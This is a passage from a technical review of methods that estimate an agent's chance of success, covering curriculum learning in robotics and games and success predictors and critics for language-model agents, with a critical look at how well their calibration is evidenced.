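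The method looks for states near the boundary between predicted success and predicted failure, where mistakes are most likely. It runs the policy from one of these states, updates a statistical model of the value with the result, and repeats. It also checks its error estimates against a separate set of about 100 states with known outcomes and adjusts them accordingly. The search stops when the adjusted estimate is low enough for every remaining candidate.

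Choosing test states in this way would normally invalidate the statistics, because the sample is deliberately unrepresentative, but Deglurkar and colleagues contribute a proof that covers this case. With about 90% confidence, the share of states with the wrong sign is at most 10% when two of the race's 12 state variables vary, 17% with three and 21% with four. These limits include error allowances of 8, 15 and 20 percentage points respectively, which they set in advance.

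In the two-variable case, a successful search needed at most 222 runs of the policy. An earlier method reached bounds of 1% or less there, but it used more samples and limited only one kind of mistake, counting a failing state as a success. It could also only raise or lower the cut-off on the original value function, which worked poorly in regions that training had rarely covered. The new method redraws the boundary and balanced the two kinds of mistake better. However, the comparisons leave out searches that hadn't finished after 70 rounds, which makes the new method look somewhat better than it is.

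A bound of 10% is also weaker than it sounds, because it is an average over all the states in the region. The mistakes may be concentrated along the boundary, where an agent most needs a reliable answer. If the policy succeeded from only a tenth of the states, predicting failure everywhere would also meet the bound.

None of the six papers measures calibration across the range of predicted probabilities. Four make a narrower comparison with true outcomes: Schramm and colleagues check the average error at the start of an episode, Zhao and colleagues the arrival time, Fontanari and colleagues the 99% threshold, and Deglurkar and colleagues the sign. The other two report only performance. Park and colleagues report the rate of task success, and Yang and colleagues report how widely and evenly the agent explores and how often it picks unreachable goals.

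A full calibration test would need no new simulation. The runs by Fontanari and colleagues already give the true success rate of each of their 1,000 states to within about 1.5 percentage points, so one could compare the predictions for those states with these rates and compute the ECE. However, if most of the states are nearly certain successes or nearly certain failures, the result would provide little evidence about calibration in the middle of the scale.

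## How do curriculum methods estimate what an agent can do?

A training curriculum is a rule for choosing which goal an agent practises next. When the only reward comes at the goal, the agent learns most from goals it sometimes reaches and sometimes misses, because it can compare the attempts that worked with those that didn't. Two attempts at the same goal have different results 50% of the time if the success rate is 50%, 18% of the time if it is 10%, and about 2% of the time if it is 1%. Hindsight relabelling helps, but the agent learns little from it about goals far beyond the states it has reached.

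An agent that picks goals at random wastes most of its practice when the goal space is large. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) tested a simulated arm that could reach less than 1% of its goal space. To find the useful goals, a curriculum needs to estimate the agent's competence and update that estimate as the agent trains.

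### Learning progress by region and module

SAGG-RIAC, the method Baranes and Oudeyer tested, searches for regions of the goal space where the agent's results are changing. Its predecessor, RIAC, tracked how quickly a robot's prediction errors fell for different motor commands, which becomes impractical as the number of joints grows. An arm with 15 joints has 30 dimensions of joint positions and speeds, but its hand moves in only two dimensions, so a robot that chooses goals for its hand has much less to explore.

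The method scores each attempt by how close the hand came to the goal. Reaching the goal scores 0, covering 80% of the distance scores −0.2, and ending up farther away than at the start scores −1. This score isn't a success probability, but it gives more information per attempt than a plain success or failure. To measure progress in a region, the method takes the last $\zeta$ attempts there and compares the scores $C$ in the older half with those in the newer half:

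$$\text{interest}=\frac{1}{\zeta}\left|\sum_{\text{older half}}C-\sum_{\text{newer half}}C\right|$$

Because the method uses the absolute value of the change in competence, the agent also practices in regions where it is getting worse, which is useful if a joint breaks. The goal space starts as one region. When a region has collected enough goals (50 in the arm experiment), the method tries several random splits and keeps the one that best separates areas where competence is changing quickly from areas where it is changing slowly. The method draws about 70% of new goals from regions chosen in proportion to their interest, 20% from anywhere in the goal space, and 10% from near the worst result in an interesting region.

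To get more data, the arm also attempted five subgoals on the way to each goal, and it recorded every position it passed through as a goal reached with the top score. Early in training, this led it to practise goals it could never reach. Some large, mostly unreachable regions had a thin strip of reachable positions at the edge, so their average score started high and fell as the arm attempted goals in the rest of the region. The method treats a falling score as interesting, so the arm practised in those regions until the method had divided them further and separated the strips from the rest.

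Baranes and Oudeyer ran each comparison 15 times. When the arm could reach most goals, choosing goals by progress led to faster learning and better final accuracy than choosing them at random. In a goal space 100 times larger than the area within reach, choosing by progress was the only one of four methods that learned efficiently. In spaces 400 and 900 times larger, it did worse than random joint movements, so a person still has to set rough limits on the goal space.

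Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, applied learning progress to a single neural-network policy that learns several kinds of task. They sorted the goals by hand into modules, such as pushing a cube or stacking one cube on another. In 10% of episodes, the agent attempts a random goal from a random module without the random actions it normally uses to explore. The competence $C_i$ for module $i$ is the success rate over its last $l$ evaluations, and its learning progress $LP_i$ is the change from the $l$ evaluations before those. With $N$ modules, the agent selects module $i$ with probability

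$$p_i=\frac{\epsilon}{N}+(1-\epsilon)\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j|LP_j|}$$

Because of the first term, the agent practices every module at least occasionally, so it can notice when a module that used to be too hard becomes learnable. The agent uses the same probabilities to choose which module to learn about from stored experience.

In one test, a sensor fault shifted the apparent position of one cube. Agents that chose modules by learning progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose them at random. In another test, Colas and colleagues started with four achievable modules and added up to seven impossible ones, which involved cubes out of the robot's reach. With seven, an agent choosing at random spends 64% of its practice on impossible goals. The advantage of using learning progress grew with the number of impossible modules. MAGELLAN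 later applied learning progress to language-model agents, replacing hand-made modules with a trained estimator.

### Sampling noise

Learning progress is hard to measure for a single goal. Suppose an agent attempts one goal 20 times and its true success rate is 0.5. The observed rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/20}$, or about 0.11, so an observed rate of 0.4 or 0.6 would be unsurprising. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.16. If practice raises the true rate from 0.5 to 0.6, a second set of 20 attempts will still show a lower success rate than the first about one time in five.

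Taking the absolute value makes this worse, because noise in either direction then counts as progress. The average measured change is about 0.13 for a goal whose success rate stays at 0.5, and about 0.15 for one whose rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so an agent that practises goals in proportion to this measure will hardly favour the improving one. It will still avoid goals that it always or never reaches, because their results don't vary. With few attempts, a learning-progress rule therefore behaves much like a rule that picks goals of medium difficulty.

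To detect a gain of 0.1 in success rate at two standard errors, an agent needs about 200 attempts before the gain and 200 after it. That is too many for a single goal, and in a continuous goal space the agent may never attempt the same goal twice. Curriculum methods therefore share data between goals. SAGG-RIAC averages over a region of the goal space and CURIOUS averages over a module, while later methods train neural networks that generalise from each goal to similar ones.

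A shared average can hide differences within the group, as it did in the regions with a reachable strip at the edge. It can also be out of date. With four modules and 10% of episodes set aside for evaluation, each module is evaluated about once every 40 episodes, so 200 evaluations take about 8,000 episodes. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their moving averages react late and that the agent keeps practising modules it has already mastered.

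### Goals of intermediate difficulty

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) uses the success rate itself instead of its rate of change. It defines a goal of intermediate difficulty as one that the current policy reaches with probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent rarely gets a reward to learn from if the probability is lower, and has little left to learn if it is higher. Developers of language models now select training prompts on the same principle.

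Their method, Goal GAN, first labels the goals from the latest round of training as intermediate or not, using the share of attempts that succeeded. Most goals have at most four attempts. With four, the observed rate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so a goal gets the label if it has at least one success and at least one failure. This makes the exact thresholds nearly irrelevant, since any lower limit between 0 and 0.25 gives the same labels. It also makes the labels unreliable:

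| True success rate | Within 0.1–0.9? | Chance of the intermediate label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.95 | No | 19% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | Yes | 59% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 88% |

The labelled goals then train a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks with opposing objectives. The generator turns random numbers into goals. The discriminator learns to separate goals with the intermediate label from all others, including the generator's own. The generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator classifies as intermediate. Two-thirds of the next practice goals come from the generator and one-third from a store of earlier goals, so the agent doesn't forget them.

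In one test, the agent moved a point through a maze with several routes. Its average success rate over all reachable positions was 1.4% after the first round of training, 53% after 10 rounds, 78% after 30 and 98% after 100. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk to any position in a U-shaped maze. It learned faster with this method than with random goals or an adapted version of SAGG-RIAC, even though only about 20% of its practice goals were of intermediate difficulty at any time.

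The labels helped, since a version that ignored them and trained the generator on every attempted goal learned more slowly. Normally the labels come from attempts made just before the latest policy update. When Florensa and colleagues instead labeled each goal from three new attempts with the updated policy, learning improved only slightly. Selecting goals by learning progress worked about as well as selecting them by difficulty, but required more attempts. The noise calculation may partly explain the similar results, since both rules avoid goals that the agent always reaches or always fails to reach.

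### Setter, solver and judge

Goal GAN reduces each success rate to a yes-or-no label. Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) extend it in *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions* by predicting the probability of success. They train three networks at the same time. The solver is the agent. The judge predicts the probability that the solver will achieve a given goal. The setter takes random numbers and a requested success probability $f$, and produces a goal of about that difficulty.

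The judge learns from one attempt per goal. A single outcome is a very noisy estimate of a success rate, but the judge uses the same network for all goals, so its predictions average over thousands of outcomes at similar goals. It is trained with a cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when its predictions equal the true probabilities. So in principle the judge should be calibrated on the goals it trains on, except that its predictions lag behind as the solver improves.

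The setter's objective has three parts. Validity encourages the setter to produce goals that the solver has already achieved, whether or not the solver was trying to. Coverage encourages varied goals. Feasibility penalises the squared difference, in log-odds, between the judge's prediction and the requested probability of success. A prediction of 0.99 for a request of 0.9 is a slightly larger error on this scale than a prediction of 0.9 for a request of 0.5, so the setter has to be precise near the ends of the range. During training the requests are uniform between 0 and 1, so the solver practises easy, medium and hard goals.

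In the main test, the solver explored a 3D room and had to bring a requested colour, or two requested colours side by side, to the centre of its view. Sometimes it had to pick up one object and carry it to another. On the two-colour task, removing any part of the setter's objective made the solver substantially worse. In a harder version, the solver had to find pairs drawn from 12 bright colours. It learned nothing when it practised only those pairs. With the setter's curriculum it eventually learned to find them, and it learned much sooner when an extra objective steered the curriculum towards the desired pairs.

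The judge and setter can also take an image of the room as input. This matters when the achievable goals change from one episode to the next, as they did when Racanière and colleagues recoloured the room each time. Solvers did better with a setter that used the image than with one that didn't.

Goal GAN did about as well as the new method at finding a location, but worse on the colour tasks, where it tended to choose goals that were too easy. It also took more computing time for the same amount of practice, partly because it attempts each goal several times to label it. Each comparison used only three training runs per method.

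### Disagreement among value functions

A curriculum can also find goals at the edge of an agent's ability without predicting success. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020) train three value functions on the same stored experience, each with a different random initialization and different random samples. All three should learn high values for easy goals and low values for goals far out of reach. Their estimates differ for goals the agent has reached only a few times, because each was trained on a different sample of limited evidence. The method, Value Disagreement Sampling, draws a set of random candidate goals and picks one with probability proportional to the standard deviation of the three values.

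This number can't be converted into a success probability. The reward in these experiments is −1 for every step away from the goal, so the networks' estimates may differ only in when the agent will arrive, not in whether it will. Their estimates can also differ for goals with little training data, however hard or easy those goals are. At the start of training, before the networks have learned anything, the choice of goals is close to random. In the mazes that Zhang and colleagues mapped, the region of disagreement then moved outwards along the boundary of what the agent could reach.

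On most of the 18 test tasks, 13 of which used a simulated robot arm or hand, the agent learned faster with this method than with random goals. However, random goals with hindsight relabelling were competitive on some tasks, so a competence estimate doesn't always add much. The comparison also included Goal GAN and ALP-GMM, a 2019 successor to SAGG-RIAC. ALP-GMM replaces SAGG-RIAC's regions with overlapping clusters and measures progress by comparing each attempt with an earlier one at a nearby goal.

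In the mazes, ten value functions worked no better than three, although ten should measure disagreement much more precisely. If the networks' errors were independent and followed a bell curve, a standard deviation computed from three values would typically be off by about half, and one computed from ten by about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need extremely accurate uncertainty estimates.

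### A learned success model with particles

Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2022), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, return to predicting success, with a small network trained on the outcomes of the last 1,000 episodes. It plays the same role as the judge, but the method has no setter. Instead, it keeps 100 candidate goals, called particles, and moves them around the goal space as the agent learns. The particles should follow the distribution

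$$p(g)\propto\exp\big(f(D(g))\big)\,V(g)$$

Here $D(g)$ is the predicted success probability and $f$ is a smooth curve that is highest for medium predictions. $V(g)$ comes from a separate model, fitted to the states the agent has reached, and keeps particles away from places like the inside of a wall. Each particle $x_i$ then moves according to a rule called Stein variational gradient descent:

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\frac{\eta}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\Big[k(x_j,x_i)\,\nabla_{x_j}\log p(x_j)+\nabla_{x_j}k(x_j,x_i)\Big]$$

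The step size is $\eta$, and $k$ measures how close two particles are and is largest when they coincide. The first term pulls particles towards goals of medium difficulty, and the second pushes them apart so they don't all settle on the same goal.

The repulsion also helps when the success model is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts success everywhere, no goal is more attractive than another, and the particles spread evenly over the known space. Some land where the agent fails, and these new failures correct the model. Castanet and colleagues prove a version of this under idealised conditions. In experiments where they added walls midway through training, the new method regained its best performance, while Goal GAN levelled off below its own best.

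Another method in the comparison, MEGA, discards goals whose estimated value is so low that they look unachievable, then chooses remaining goals near states the agent has rarely reached, without aiming for medium difficulty. On a task where a robot arm pushes a block through a maze on a table, the new method averaged a success rate of 0.8 over all valid goals within 10 million steps, while MEGA barely reached 0.5. According to Castanet and colleagues, MEGA finds nearly every place the agent can reach but has no way to return to places the agent hasn't mastered. The results were about equal in a simpler maze and on a pick-and-place task without obstacles.

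The success model's output matches the true probability of success only when about half of recent attempts succeed. Before each update, the training algorithm repeats examples of the rarer outcome until successes and failures are equally common. This gives the network enough examples of both outcomes to learn the boundary between them, but it also skews the predictions. If 10% of recent attempts succeeded, balancing multiplies the predicted odds of success by nine, so a well-fitted model predicts 0.5 for goals with a true success rate of 10%. If 90% succeeded, the model underestimates instead, predicting 0.5 for goals with a true rate of 90%.

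### Is faster learning evidence of accurate forecasts?

A competence estimate can help an agent learn faster even if it is inaccurate, because a curriculum uses the estimate only to choose goals, and many inaccurate estimates lead to the same choices as accurate ones. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of goals with success rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, and it estimates these rates as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A curriculum that selects goals with estimates near 0.5 will choose the same goals as it would with perfect estimates. Yet the expected calibration error is 0.2, and a robot that attempts only goals with an estimate above 0.9 would reject every goal, including those it always reaches.

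The experiments are consistent with this. Better labels helped Goal GAN only a little, and adding more networks did not help Value Disagreement Sampling. In the sensor-fault test, CURIOUS only had to detect that one of four success rates had dropped.

Learning speed also depends on parts of the system unrelated to forecasting. When Castanet and colleagues kept their rule for scoring goals but replaced the particles with a GAN, performance fell to about the level of Goal GAN. When they instead kept the particles and removed the success model, the agent practised evenly over the space it had reached, and it did worse than the full method but still relatively well. Faster learning is therefore weak evidence that a success model is calibrated, and somewhat better evidence that it can roughly separate goals at the edge of the agent's competence from other goals.

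Only Racanière and colleagues compare predicted success with observed success directly. On the two-colour task, the judge's average prediction for the setter's goals soon matched the solver's average score on them. This alone is a weak test, because a judge that gave every goal the same prediction could pass it. Racanière and colleagues also requested single-colour goals at success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and averaged the results over three pairs of setter and solver. The solver's scores were slightly above the requested rates. This is consistent with a delay in the judge's training, since it learns from attempts by an earlier, less skilled solver.

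The second comparison shows that the judge and setter together can tell easier goals from harder ones, with roughly correct averages at three levels. It doesn't show that the forecast for any single goal is right. A group of goals with an average score of 0.25 might contain goals that each succeed a quarter of the time, or one that always succeeds for every three that never do. Repeated attempts at the same goals would distinguish these cases, but the judge's training uses only one attempt per goal. The setter also produced the goals in both comparisons, and the judge trains on the setter's goals, so its forecasts may be less accurate for goals that a person chooses.

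## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

Language-model agents get most of their goals from people, in free text. Researchers developed the methods described so far for mazes and robot arms, where five conditions usually hold: the goal space is defined in advance, a program can check success, the agent can restart from the same state, it can make many attempts, and its policy stays roughly the same while researchers measure it.

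### What the methods assume

A language-model agent can also have a goal space, which *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) defines as a space of natural-language descriptions. But it is hard to tell which of these goals are close together. In a maze, an agent that reaches one cell can usually reach the next, so a network can estimate the success rate for a cell from the rates for nearby cells. Two text requests can differ by one word even though one is routine and the other impossible, so an estimator has to learn which differences in wording affect success.

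Benchmarks make success easy to check. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), a method for fine-tuning agents, uses a web benchmark where a run succeeds if the agent brings the website to a target state within a step limit. Coding benchmarks run tests on the finished code. However, *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng et al., 2026) cites studies in which such tests passed wrong solutions and failed correct ones. A predictor trained on test results learns how likely the agent is to pass the tests, which may differ from how likely it is to satisfy the user. For a request such as "make this report clearer", there may be no test.

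Researchers can restart a simulator from the same state thousands of times, but an agent on a live airline website can't book the same seat twice. Each real task therefore gives only one outcome, so a predictor has to pool outcomes from similar tasks, as Racanière and colleagues' judge did.

Attempts also take a lot of computation. Gaven and colleagues trained their agents for 500,000 episodes of at most 15 actions each. In Yao and colleagues' work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, one attempt by the language model Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 3.15 million tokens. At that rate, 500,000 attempts would take about 1.6 trillion tokens.

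The last condition, a fixed policy, is the easiest to break by accident. *Agentic ESOpt* treats the success rate as depending on both the model's weights and outside context, such as written skills in the prompt. A new prompt or tool therefore changes the policy even if the weights stay the same. Curriculum methods handle gradual change because they keep fitting recent outcomes, but a new prompt can make all the earlier outcomes out of date at once.

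Yao and colleagues tested how well one predictor, OpenHands Critic, transfers. Its developers trained this value function by temporal-difference learning on recorded coding runs from outside sources. Yao and colleagues used it to choose the most promising of eight runs per task after the first 20, 40, 60 or 80 turns. With Nemotron, the runs it chose succeeded 58% to 60% of the time, compared with 59% for random choices and 76% for perfect ones. With another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, they succeeded 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 65% for random choices. Yao and colleagues conclude that learned critics can be sensitive to changes in the policy and in the software around it. However, a critic that was weak to begin with would give similar results.

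### A competence estimator built on the agent's own model

MAGELLAN, an estimator by Gaven and colleagues, handles goals written in text, but it does so in a small game called Little-Zoo. The game meets every other condition except a fixed policy. Each goal combines an instruction with a starting scene. The agent can walk to objects, pick up at most two, and release them on other objects to combine them. Water turns a seed into a plant, a plant turns a baby herbivore into an adult, and an adult herbivore turns a baby carnivore into an adult. Growing a lion takes at least 10 actions, and the game allows 15.

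Most goals are impossible because something is missing from the scene. For example, if a scene has two kinds of seed, a baby cow and a baby coyote, the agent can't grow the coyote because there is no water for the seeds. An estimator has to account for the whole chain of ingredients to predict that such a goal is impossible. About 92% of the roughly 20 million possible goals are impossible. To keep training manageable, Gaven and colleagues drew smaller sets with 80% impossible goals, 16% that involve picking something up, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore. A set of 25,000 goals has only about 30 carnivore goals, so an agent that picks goals at random attempts one roughly every 800 episodes.

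The agent is Flan-T5, a language model with 248 million parameters, trained to play by reinforcement learning. The estimator starts from the same model and receives the same prompt, which lists the goal, the objects in the scene and what the agent is holding. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of text, using a small network that takes the model's internal representation of the prompt as input. Training changes only this small network and two sets of added weights called adapters, one for acting and one for estimating.

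After each episode, the goal and its result $r$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) go into a store of the latest 5,000 episodes. The estimator learns from this store by minimising the binary cross-entropy, the same kind of loss that trains the judge of Racanière and colleagues:

$$\text{loss}=-r\log C_\theta(g)-(1-r)\log\big(1-C_\theta(g)\big)$$

Here $C_\theta(g)$ is the estimated competence on goal $g$, with estimator weights $\theta$. If the agent fails, the loss is 2.3 for an estimate of 0.9, 0.7 for an estimate of 0.5, and 0.1 for an estimate of 0.1.

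Newer results count for more in training, in proportion to their position in the store. This helps the estimator keep up as the agent improves, but it would still react slowly to a sudden change. If someone rewrote the agent's prompt, it would take about 1,500 new episodes before half of the training samples came from the changed agent.

To measure learning progress, the system keeps the last 100 versions of the estimator's weights, which span 3,200 updates of the policy. It then compares the newest version with the oldest:

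$$\text{progress}(g)=\big|C_{\theta_{\text{new}}}(g)-C_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(g)\big|$$

If the network's new weights give a 0.4 chance of success at growing a lion in a certain scene and its old weights give 0.1, the progress is 0.3. An impossible goal that gets 0.02 from both has no progress. Because the network generalises between goals, the system can estimate progress even on a goal the agent has never attempted. Once training is under way, the agent picks 80% of its goals in proportion to this estimate and the rest at random.

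Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with two older approaches. Per-goal tracking keeps a separate record for every goal. Expert grouping pools results within five categories that a person defines in advance, including one for all the impossible goals. Over eight training runs with 25,000 goals, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to bring agents to at least 90% success in all four categories of possible goals. Agents with expert groups learned faster. When they practiced at random, they picked a category first, so only about a fifth of that practice went to impossible goals, compared with four-fifths for MAGELLAN.

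The estimator worked best when training could change the model's representations. When Gaven and colleagues trained only the small network on top of the original model, the agents got no further than growing plants. The agents mastered herbivores but not carnivores when acting and estimating shared one adapter. As with the earlier curricula, better learning is only indirect evidence of better estimates.

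### Errors on unseen goals

The more direct test used goals that the agents had never practised. Every 5,000 episodes, Gaven and colleagues ran each agent on 64 unseen goals per category and compared its success rate with the estimates. These are the average errors over the whole of training:

| Goal | MAGELLAN | Per-goal tracking | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
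| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Per-goal tracking has no record of an unseen goal, so its estimate is always 0 and its error equals the agent's success rate. It scores perfectly on carnivores only because its agents never learned to grow one. Beating it is therefore weak evidence for MAGELLAN. The comparison with expert groups is more informative. That method receives the correct category of every new goal, and MAGELLAN comes within 0.02 of it without this help.

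Both methods overestimated how well the agents' skills would carry over to new carnivore goals. The averages also leave out impossible goals, which make up 80% of the set and are the ones an agent most needs to decline. When Gaven and colleagues mapped the estimator's internal representations for one training run, impossible goals were grouped by the missing ingredient, although a few possible carnivore goals were mixed in.

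The errors are averages for each category, so overestimates and underestimates within a category may partly cancel out. Gaven and colleagues don't provide a calibration curve, which would check high and low estimates separately.

Another test replaced all the practice goals with unseen ones partway through training. If the agent was making progress at that point, it kept learning about as well with MAGELLAN as with expert groups. If its progress had stalled on every goal, it found something new to learn sooner with expert groups than with MAGELLAN.

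The unseen goals in Little-Zoo are new combinations of familiar objects and instructions, but a real agent may be asked to use a tool or do a kind of task that never appeared in training. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small models and controlled game to real-world settings.

### A language model's judgement before training

Learning progress gives no guidance about a goal if the agent has never succeeded at it or at any similar goal. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) get guidance on such goals by consulting a language model before training. They tested this on 256 text goals in Craftax, a survival game where the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. The agent that plays is a smaller neural network, not a language model, and it receives each goal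 as a numerical encoding of the text.

For each goal $m$, the language model picks a few other goals that the agent should be able to achieve before practice on $m$ is likely to help. The method combines these choices with the agent's measured success rates:

$$f(m)=E_0(m)+\sum_{s}E(s,m)\,\hat P(s)$$

$\hat P(s)$ is the success rate on goal $s$, and $E(s,m)$ is the weight the language model gives to $s$ as a sign of readiness for $m$. $E_0(m)$ is the weight for learning $m$ from scratch, and all the weights for one goal add up to 1. Suppose the signs of readiness for collecting 64 wood are collecting 32 wood, with weight 0.7, and making a pickaxe, with weight 0.3. An agent that succeeds at collecting 32 wood 90% of the time and at making a pickaxe 100% of the time has a readiness of 0.93.

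Pappalardo and colleagues call this number feasibility, but it estimates whether practice will lead to progress. It does not estimate whether any policy could achieve the goal, or the agent's probability of success. In one run, success at collecting 32 wood led the method to assign more practice on collecting 64, even though the agent's success rate at 64 was still zero.

The language model also judges which goals help with which others, so that progress on a goal counts for more if it leads towards the target. After about 1.5 billion steps of training towards a single target, the full method clearly outperformed learning progress alone on three of four targets:

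| Target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On the fourth, defeating a skeleton, the full method learned faster than learning progress alone but finished at about the same level. When all 256 goals counted equally, it again learned somewhat faster and finished at about the same level. The exception was an agent that could use behaviour it had learned for other goals. That agent averaged 31.3% success with the full method and 25.5% with learning progress alone.

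Most of the benefit came from the links between goals. The readiness estimate often helped agents improve sooner but did not consistently improve their final results. Agents kept some of the benefit even when Pappalardo and colleagues randomly shuffled the goals in the map of helpful links, partly because some shuffled maps still favoured useful preparation by chance. These gains are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the readiness estimates are.

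### Weighting a model's preferences by the chance of success

A value function can also guide a language model without any change to the model's weights. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, did this with SayCan, a system for a kitchen robot with a fixed list of skills such as "pick up the sponge". When a person asks for help with a spilled drink, the language model PaLM gives each skill a probability of being a useful next step. Value functions estimate the chance that the robot can complete each skill from its current state. The robot then chooses the skill with the highest product:

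$$\text{score}=P(\text{useful next step}\mid\text{request})\times P(\text{skill succeeds}\mid\text{state})$$

Suppose PaLM gives 0.6 to picking up a sponge and 0.3 to finding one. If no sponge is in view, the chance of success might be 0.1 for picking one up and 0.9 for finding one. Multiplying the two numbers for each action gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

Dividing the work this way avoids most of the difficulties with free text. Only the language model has to interpret the request, and the value functions cover short skills that the robot can practise many times. Human raters watched videos of these attempts and judged whether each one succeeded.

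In a mock kitchen, raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans for 101 requests to be correct, compared with 67% when the robot used PaLM's preferences alone. The difference was largest for 11 requests that depended on the robot's situation, such as whether it was already holding the object. For these, the value functions raised the share of correct plans from 18% to 64%.

These results didn't require accurate probabilities. Ahn and colleagues rescaled the values for picking up objects by hand, so that a raw value of 0.2 or less became 0, 0.35 became 0.5, and 0.5 or more became 1. They set the chance of successfully putting an object down to 1 in every state. The robot also picked up objects with a policy trained on human demonstrations, because it succeeded more often, but the values estimated the success of a different policy, trained by reinforcement learning.

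The robot later gained skills for opening and closing drawers, with a simple rule that these were possible whenever it stood next to the drawer. It planned correctly on all 21 test requests but completed only 33% of them. The rule was good enough for choosing the next step, but it greatly overestimated the chance of success.

### Scoring possible futures in free text

SayCan's value functions can score only the skills on its list. In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) trained value functions that score outcomes described in ordinary language, such as "the donor is intrigued by the charity and wants to learn more". They used a cheap model's recorded attempts to guide GPT-4, a more capable model whose weights they couldn't change.

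The recordings came mainly from GPT-3.5, which shopped in a simulated online store called WebShop, played the deduction game Avalon and tried to persuade simulated donors to give to a charity. One language model summarised each state, and another converted the summaries into lists of numbers. A small network used these lists to learn the value of a goal given the current state and the agent's thought (its plan for the next step). The training goals were states that occurred later in the same recording.

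Before acting, GPT-4 proposes a thought. A language model then describes two good and two bad outcomes that might follow, and the network scores each one. In one persuasion example, GPT-4 planned to talk about the charity's achievements. The network scored the outcome in which the donor became intrigued at 0.11 and the one in which the donor stayed unconvinced at 0.58. GPT-4 then changed its plan and offered financial reports to answer the donor's doubts.

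On WebShop, GPT-4 with this feedback met every condition of the request in 48% of 100 test runs, compared with 27% for GPT-4 with ordinary step-by-step prompting. A rival method that simulated 30 possible futures also reached 48%, but took 46 seconds per decision instead of 5. In Avalon, the win rate rose from 21% to 47%. When the network gave GPT-4 a single estimate of overall success instead of scores for specific outcomes, the WebShop result fell back to 27%, no better than with ordinary prompting.

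Hong and colleagues describe the scores as likelihoods of reaching a goal, but the training method gives several reasons to doubt this. The network is trained with the same kind of expectile loss as Park and colleagues' robot planner, here at a level of 0.8. If 40% of the recorded thoughts in a state lead to an outcome and the others never do, the state gets a value of 0.73. The score therefore suits an agent that chooses better thoughts than the recorded one usually did. GPT-4 may be such an agent, since it is more capable than GPT-3.5, but the training doesn't adjust the score to GPT-4's own results.

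When training goals always come from later in the same recording, the data also contains no examples of outcomes that never happened. Zhao and colleagues added goals from other sources to fill this gap. Hong and colleagues report task performance but don't compare the scores with how often the outcomes occurred. They also note that each new task needs its own value function, so the method can't yet score an arbitrary request.

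### Newer predictors in text, web and software tasks

Several systems from 2026 estimate success during a run and use the estimate to train or steer a language-model agent. Two of them start from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a value function, called the critic, alongside the policy. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic to compare the predicted results of different actions. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) adds a second output to the critic, trained to predict whether the task will eventually succeed.

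For software, Yao and colleagues have a language model score unfinished runs against a checklist for the task, using lessons from earlier runs with known results. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small critics that guide larger coding agents. These systems differ in whether they measure the accuracy of the predictions or only the performance of the agent:

| Work | Tasks | Accuracy of predictions | Task performance |
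|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Household and science text games | 57% of action pairs in the right order | Household success up from 63.5% to 87.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | WebShop and four other benchmarks | Order of actions and fit to results | Success up by as much as 4.1 points |
| Yao and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 60–65% of pairs of runs in the right order | Success of chosen runs up from 63.4% to 67.6% |
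| *Steer, Don't Solve* | SWE-bench Verified | Not in the main results | Issues resolved up by 5.6 to 16.0 points |

For robots, the planner of Park and colleagues from 2025 has a similar structure to SayCan, and they report only task success.

In theory, the critic that scored 57% in the table should output a success probability. Gao and colleagues use no discount, reward only task completion, and include a step counter in the prompt, so an exact value would equal the chance of success within the 40-step limit. The 57% is less poor than it looks because the test is noisy, estimating each action's true chance of success from only three runs. If two actions succeed 50% and 60% of the time, three runs of each put them in the right order in only 63% of the cases where the results differ, so even a perfect critic would score 63% on such pairs.

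The critic was also more reliable when the difference between two actions was large. It correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three runs and the other in none. This helps explain how the critic could be useful even though its rankings were weak on average. The agent succeeded 70.4% of the time when it chose among four proposed actions by the value the critic gave to each one's actual next state, compared with 56.9% when it took the most common proposal.

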